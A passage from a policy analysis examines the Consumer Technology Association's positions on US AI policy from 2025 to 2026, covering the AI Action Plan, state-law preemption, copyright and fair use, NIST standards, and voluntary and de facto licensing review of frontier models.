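| Export controls aligned with allies, and a stronger enforcement agency | New controls and more monitoring, but no general promise of resources | Partly adopted |
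| Fewer trade barriers and no tariffs that raise prices | "Secondary tariffs" as a way to make allies follow export controls | Absent |
| Freedom to use secure data centers abroad | Exports of American AI systems, but no policy on this point | Absent |

By this count, the White House adopted three of the 15 requests, partly adopted four and left out eight. Some of the omissions mean little, because presidents do not normally set tariffs or vehicle safety rules in an AI strategy. Dividing the requests differently would also change the totals.

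The leasing request was CTA's clearest defeat. On the day he published the plan, Trump signed *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which revoked Order 14141 entirely. But he told the Interior and Energy departments to authorize data center projects at federal sites, and the Defense Department to lease suitable land on military bases. He also spoke of "bold, large-scale industrial plans" and ordered an initiative to support large projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

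The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) cites "DEI and climate requirements" as the objection to Biden's order, whereas CTA had objected to the leasing. CTA had only partly sought the revocation, and it came with more of the industrial policy that CTA had criticized. The new terms may still have suited its members better, since Trump dropped Biden's clean-power conditions and offered money.

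CTA may have had little influence on the parts of the plan that matched its requests. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of endorsements, the AI developer Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. Groups representing software companies and wholesalers also said the plan reflected their recommendations. Seven weeks before CTA filed its requests, Trump had already committed to removing barriers to AI.

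In the plan, the White House adopted none of CTA's requests on ENERGY STAR, tariffs or self-driving vehicles. These issues matter especially to companies that make and sell physical products, whose membership distinguishes CTA from groups that mainly represent software firms. This suggests CTA did best when it asked for what much of the industry and the administration already wanted.

### CTA's reception of the plan

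CTA publicly praised the plan and did not suggest that the result was mixed. Shapiro congratulated Trump when the plan appeared, and the next day, 24 July, he interviewed Kratsios at CTA's Innovation House on Capitol Hill. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Spotlights White House AI Action Plan at Innovation House Event* (2025) quotes Shapiro calling the plan "a strong, strategic move" and Fabrizio calling it "a turning point" that gave innovators "a clearer runway". Kratsios said the administration wanted a plan "in service of all Americans".

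CTA said the plan matched its policy agenda on three points: cutting red tape for AI developers, mobilizing energy and infrastructure, and laying the foundation for public-private partnerships. It repeated the list almost word for word on 30 July. All three points are accurate, but they are so broad that nearly any business group could have claimed them. On energy, for instance, CTA and the White House agreed that data centers needed more power, but CTA's specific proposals on transmission lines and ENERGY STAR were missing from the plan.

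CTA may have seen no advantage in airing complaints beside an official it hoped to keep working with. It could also raise them elsewhere, such as in its press releases for 31 July and 1 August, which were about Trump's new tariffs.

### The critics and CTA's case

Consumer and privacy groups condemned the plan on the day it appeared. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and privacy, said the plan pursued "deregulation at all costs while disadvantaging consumers". He also objected to the use of federal land for "dirty data centers". His group and CTA thus took the same side on leasing federal land, but for quite different reasons.

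*Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of ignoring well-documented harms to people and the environment. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech". EPIC had joined more than 90 organizations in calling for a rival "People's AI Action Plan". EPIC and the coalition also saw in the administration's plan an attempt to revive a ban on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected.

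EPIC's charge that the White House ignored harms is too sweeping. The plan includes research on why AI systems behave as they do, tests of whether they could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and measures against fake evidence in court. It has much less on the everyday problems that concern consumer groups, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs.

The critics had a stronger case about the FTC. The White House wanted to review every investigation the agency had opened under Biden, to make sure that none advanced legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted to review all the agency's final orders and settlements and change any that failed the same test. EPIC described this as a review of Biden-era enforcement, but the proposal was broader, because it set no date limit on the orders and settlements. The White House did not define "unduly", so the effect of the reviews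 depends largely on how officials interpret the word.

CTA does not appear to have answered either group directly, but it had made the opposing case in March. It argued that broad rules would delay benefits people were already getting, such as better medical images, and cited a Harvard-led study in which consultants who used AI produced work of 40 percent higher quality. It said complicated rules would hurt startups and small firms most, an argument that also addresses the charge of favoring Big Tech. It also said that existing laws and sector regulations already protected consumers because they applied to companies that used AI.

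The first argument does not address the critics' point, because a technology can be useful to most people and still harm some of them. The argument about small firms is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone, but weaker for the plan as a whole, because few startups build data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. CTA's best argument is the one from existing law, but it depends on agencies enforcing that law. The FTC is one of the main agencies that enforce it for consumers, and the White House was asking for a review of the FTC's cases.

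## CTA's positions on state laws, copyright, standards and frontier models since the Action Plan

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) supported the review of FTC cases. In its 27 October 2025 filing to OSTP, it singled out orders based on "novel interpretations" of the agency's power over unfair practices. Its examples included two 2024 actions in which the FTC accused data companies of unlawfully selling sensitive location data. CTA thought the restrictions on such data might impede AI training.

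In the same filing, CTA renewed its call for a federal privacy law that would override state laws, and said the law should not let individuals sue. Consumers would then depend more heavily on federal enforcement, some of which CTA wanted the government to reconsider. CTA's campaign against state AI laws therefore matters more, because those laws also protect consumers.

### State laws

In its March 2025 filing, the Consumer Technology Association counted 781 AI bills in 47 state legislatures in the first 66 days of the year. It used the count to support its request for a federal statute.

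The White House offered much less in the AI Action Plan. In the text reproduced by AGORA, it opposed sending federal AI money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but said Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, called the funding proposal a "lever against state-level regulation", though a state could keep its law if it gave up some federal money.

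In September 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) praised the AI Action Plan to a Senate subcommittee, then immediately credited the administration with "calling for a moratorium on the state-by-state patchwork of AI regulation". The plan contains no moratorium. CTA may have been thinking of the administration's earlier lobbying in Congress, but senators at a hearing on the plan would naturally have read the sentence as describing the plan. Seven weeks later, CTA asked OSTP to "formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws", which suggests it knew that no formal call existed.

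In 2023, CTA proposed that companies accept some federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws. A moratorium would instead give companies relief from state laws first, and Congress might never add the duties.

Shapiro was more careful about the source in his October Washington Examiner article, attributing the call for a federal law to Trump's speech launching the plan. He quoted the president's warning that if all 50 states regulate AI separately, "the most restrictive one will be the one that rules". But he overstated Colorado's law, saying the state would soon require large AI platforms "to test for every possible harmful use". The law is about algorithmic discrimination, a much narrower subject. In its March filing, CTA had cited one of the law's provisions as a precedent for the safe harbor it wanted, because the provision lets companies defend themselves by showing that they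 followed the NIST framework.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 went further than the plan. He created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and took steps to withhold broadband and other federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In CTA's statement that day, Shapiro said the order gave innovators "breathing room" and lawmakers "the runway to craft smart national policy" (CTA, 2025). Shapiro also described "a policy of preempting state and local AI laws". That was the order's aim, although the order could not itself preempt any laws.

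Shapiro also complained of "more than 1200 conflicting bills", of which states had passed over 100, but he gave no evidence that they all conflicted. In January 2026, the Consumer Technology Association replaced its reference to a moratorium with "an end to the state-by-state patchwork". The new phrase fairly described the administration's policy after the December order, but it still misdescribed the Action Plan.

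Aalok Mehta, who runs the AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticized the order the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. He pointed out that Congress had already twice refused to block state AI laws in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from that summer's budget bill, and a later attempt to block the laws through the annual defense bill also failed.

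Mehta agreed with CTA that preemption is a worthwhile goal and that differing state privacy laws burden small firms most. But he objected to blocking state laws before a federal framework exists. He saw little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development, and said many addressed well-documented harms. He also doubted promises of later legislation, because Congress had failed for more than 20 years to pass a comprehensive privacy law. He cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

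CTA's best reply is that the costs of complying with many different laws will grow, and that small firms will already have paid them if lawmakers wait for proof. Mehta accepted that fragmentation would probably get worse. But CTA usually cites the number of bills, which is weak evidence of what compliance costs. The argument about sequence is also hard for CTA to answer, because it has been asking Congress for a privacy law for years.

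The administration sent Congress its own proposals in March 2026. The Consumer Technology Association responded that "one rulebook for AI will end the chaos of conflicting state AI laws". The proposals left room for some state rules. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes the White House's recommendation that states should still be able to enforce "generally applicable laws protecting children". CTA agreed that children needed special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated, which are both common subjects of the state bills it had criticized.

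CTA was more guarded about a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June. The draft would set up a federal framework and, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), "temporarily preempt certain state AI laws". In a statement from CTA (2026), Fabrizio said the draft "helps advance the conversation" and praised the sponsors' collaboration, but she did not endorse the text. CTA may have wanted time to study it, but temporary preemption of some state AI laws is far less than the permanent preemption of all of them that CTA's 2023 framework proposed.

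The Consumer Federation of America (2026) rejected the draft bill outright. It said the bill would let AI companies act "with impunity" while often preventing states from protecting their residents. It urged Congress to pass separate bills on privacy, scams and chatbots instead.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that by late November, technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal "floor". A floor usually means a minimum standard that states may exceed, which would not give CTA the single rulebook it wants.

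The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal preemption effort since the December order. The title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) summarizes its legal position. EPIC is right about presidents but slightly overstates the limits on agencies, which can sometimes override state law with regulations that Congress has authorized. The two sides were still arguing on 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a debate between EPIC's director, a Utah legislator and an industry representative.

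### Copyright

AI developers train their models on huge collections of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. In the United States, they often rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts decide case by case whether it applies.

In March 2025, CTA asked the administration to "establish" that fair use covers training on publicly available copyrighted material, "so long as rights holders can opt out". It argued that this would protect owners while sparing developers "unpredictable and lengthy negotiations". The administration could take that position but could not settle the legal question. CTA's condition was a concession, because copyright owners cannot normally opt out of fair use. The European Union has a similar opt-out rule, although CTA warns against copying European regulation.

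The White House did not mention copyright or fair use in the plan's recommendations, but Trump raised the subject in his speech on 23 July. He said an AI program could not succeed if its developers had to pay for every article or book, because "it's not doable" (IPI, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, 2025). He accepted that AI should not copy or plagiarize an article, but according to Clifford (*Trump Says AI Should Be Able to Use Some Copyrighted Material*, 2025), he also said it must be able to learn from one without "the complexity of contract negotiations".

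This was close to CTA's argument but did not include the opt-out. It was also not settled policy. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) reports that officials later told Politico the administration thought courts should decide the question.

CTA nevertheless told the Senate in September that the administration was "affirming fair use as the foundation for AI training". That stretches what the speech said and is wrong about the plan. In its January 2026 statement to the House, CTA replaced the phrase with "reaffirming the use of publicly available data" and left the rest of the sentence almost unchanged, without explaining why. The new wording avoids a legal claim that the plan does not support, but it also obscures the dispute, since a newspaper article can be free to read online and still be under copyright.

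In its March 2026 proposals, the White House suggested legislation to help creators bargain with AI developers over licenses, but said the legislation "should not address when or whether such licensing is required". Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators* warns that this limitation could make the system "a paper tiger". CTA welcomed the proposals and agreed that Congress should not restrict AI companies from relying on fair use. It did not mention licensing or the opt-out.

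As far as its public statements show, CTA has not withdrawn the opt-out, but none of these later statements mention it. Without the opt-out, CTA's position is considerably better for developers than for rights holders.

### Standards and voluntary commitments

CTA had endorsed the NIST AI Risk Management Framework since 2023. In the AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. CTA supported a revision in its October 2025 filing for a different reason, calling the update "urgent" because state bills increasingly cited the framework as a "de-facto baseline and regulatory anchor".

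Elsewhere in the filing, CTA asked that companies following both the framework and NIST's separate cybersecurity guidance be "deemed compliant for AI governance purposes". It also wanted the framework to count as a defense in liability cases. CTA was thus asking the federal government to give the framework legal weight, although it objected when states did so.

The two requests can be compatible. CTA could want NIST to improve the framework before Congress bases a safe harbor on it. It could also object to a state turning the framework into a list of duties, but not to a federal law that uses it to protect companies from liability. Colorado's law complicates the second explanation because it also uses the framework to protect companies from liability, and CTA had cited that provision with approval.

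The revision would also do little about the stated problem, which only preemption would solve. States could cite a revised framework as easily as the original, and removing three topics would not make it less useful as a baseline. Revision might even make the safe harbor less valuable in the short term, since companies would have to check their programs against a new version.

Verifying that a company had followed the framework would be difficult, since organizations can pick the elements that suit them. In March 2025, CTA still wanted to allow self-certification, and it named ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, as an alternative basis for the safe harbor. Companies could easily get legal protection by self-certifying to a flexible document, so the safe harbor might also protect careless companies.

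CTA did not repeat its call for revision when it wrote to NIST, the agency that developed the framework. In a filing of 9 March 2026 on the security of AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks, CTA (2026) asked NIST to build on the framework's "strong foundation" and reinforce its core principles. CTA also promoted its own new standard on security threats to machine-learning systems. The difference may be due to the filing's narrower subject or to its audience, since CTA had addressed its October call for revision to a White House office that wanted the framework changed.

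Once Biden's mandates were gone, CTA also asked the administration to "formally dissolve or sunset" the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023, saying their status was unclear. This seems inconsistent with Petricone's argument in November 2023 that Biden did not need mandates because leading companies had already agreed to safety protocols.

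There is a reasonable case for ending the voluntary commitments, because a company might want to know whether a promise to a former administration still counts. But the government could have clarified that without ending them, or replaced them with new ones, and CTA proposed neither. CTA consistently preferred voluntary measures to mandates, but was less consistent in treating these particular measures as a reason not to regulate.

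On computer chips, CTA held more closely to its preference for standards before mandates. In the plan, the White House had proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to keep them out of countries of concern. CTA objected to the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would have required manufacturers to build in location checks, arguing that no feasible method existed and that tracking might drive foreign customers to other suppliers. It asked that NIST first study feasibility and write standards, and that manufacturers have at least two years to comply.

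### Frontier models

In March 2025, CTA made an exception to its dislike of mandates by asking for "narrowly tailored requirements" for frontier models that reach capabilities related to national security. It also asked for research on measuring those capabilities. By October it had softened its opposition to foreign testing mandates, saying that any mandatory test should take place in "the country where a company is based", which for American developers would mean testing by the United States.

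The White House included the research in its plan but not the requirements. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons "in partnership with" their developers. On this point, CTA had accepted more regulation than the administration proposed.

The administration's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A White House economic adviser suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves medicines. Mehta and Lauryn Williams write in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Trump postponed a planned order in May after technology executives objected. The government's period of early access fell from 90 days in a leaked draft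 to 30 in the final text.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains how the review is supposed to work:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the development of classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
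3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen their defenses.

Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble ones in Biden's Order 14110. Trump's order relies on tests of what a model can do, whereas Biden's used computing power as its initial threshold. The change addresses CTA's 2024 complaint that computing power was a poor guide to risk. However, because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance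 whether its model is covered.

Two other technology trade groups responded the same day. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) welcomed the voluntary framework and its protections for confidential information. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026) was more cautious, saying it hoped the framework "remains voluntary as intended".

CTA does not appear to have commented publicly on the order. Its press releases of 2 and 3 June were about a nominee to a trade commission and grants for accessibility programs, and its 4 June statement on the Obernolte-Trahan draft did not mention the order. It may have given its views privately. Few of its members build frontier models, but CTA had attacked Biden's reporting duty even though that also affected only a small group of companies.

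The voluntary system soon came under strain. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely only after the administration approved, according to Axios.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that these events had turned the voluntary framework into licensing in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) stressed that the administration still had not released the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

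In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argued more fully that no single step created a licensing system, but that after the action against Anthropic other developers had to treat government requests as threats. He considered Biden's requirements small by comparison. He accepted that the government might have had legitimate reasons to restrict Mythos, and wanted Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

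The critics included Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had predicted "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed the order, and that events had proved him right. Mehta and Williams had called the order "light-touch" based on its text.

"Licensing" reasonably describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before a general release. It is less clear whether every new frontier model now needs such agreement, because the export controls rested on a separate legal power, OpenAI formally agreed to the delay, and the unpublished framework may or may not set consistent rules.

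The system partly matches CTA's stated position, because it is limited to a few models with dangerous capabilities and an American agency tests American companies. But its criteria are secret and decisions are made case by case, so it provides neither the security protocols CTA wanted developed with standards organizations nor the "certainty" that Fabrizio said on 4 June innovators needed. CTA's most recent known position on testing before release dates from October 2025, before the government had forced an American developer to withdraw a model.
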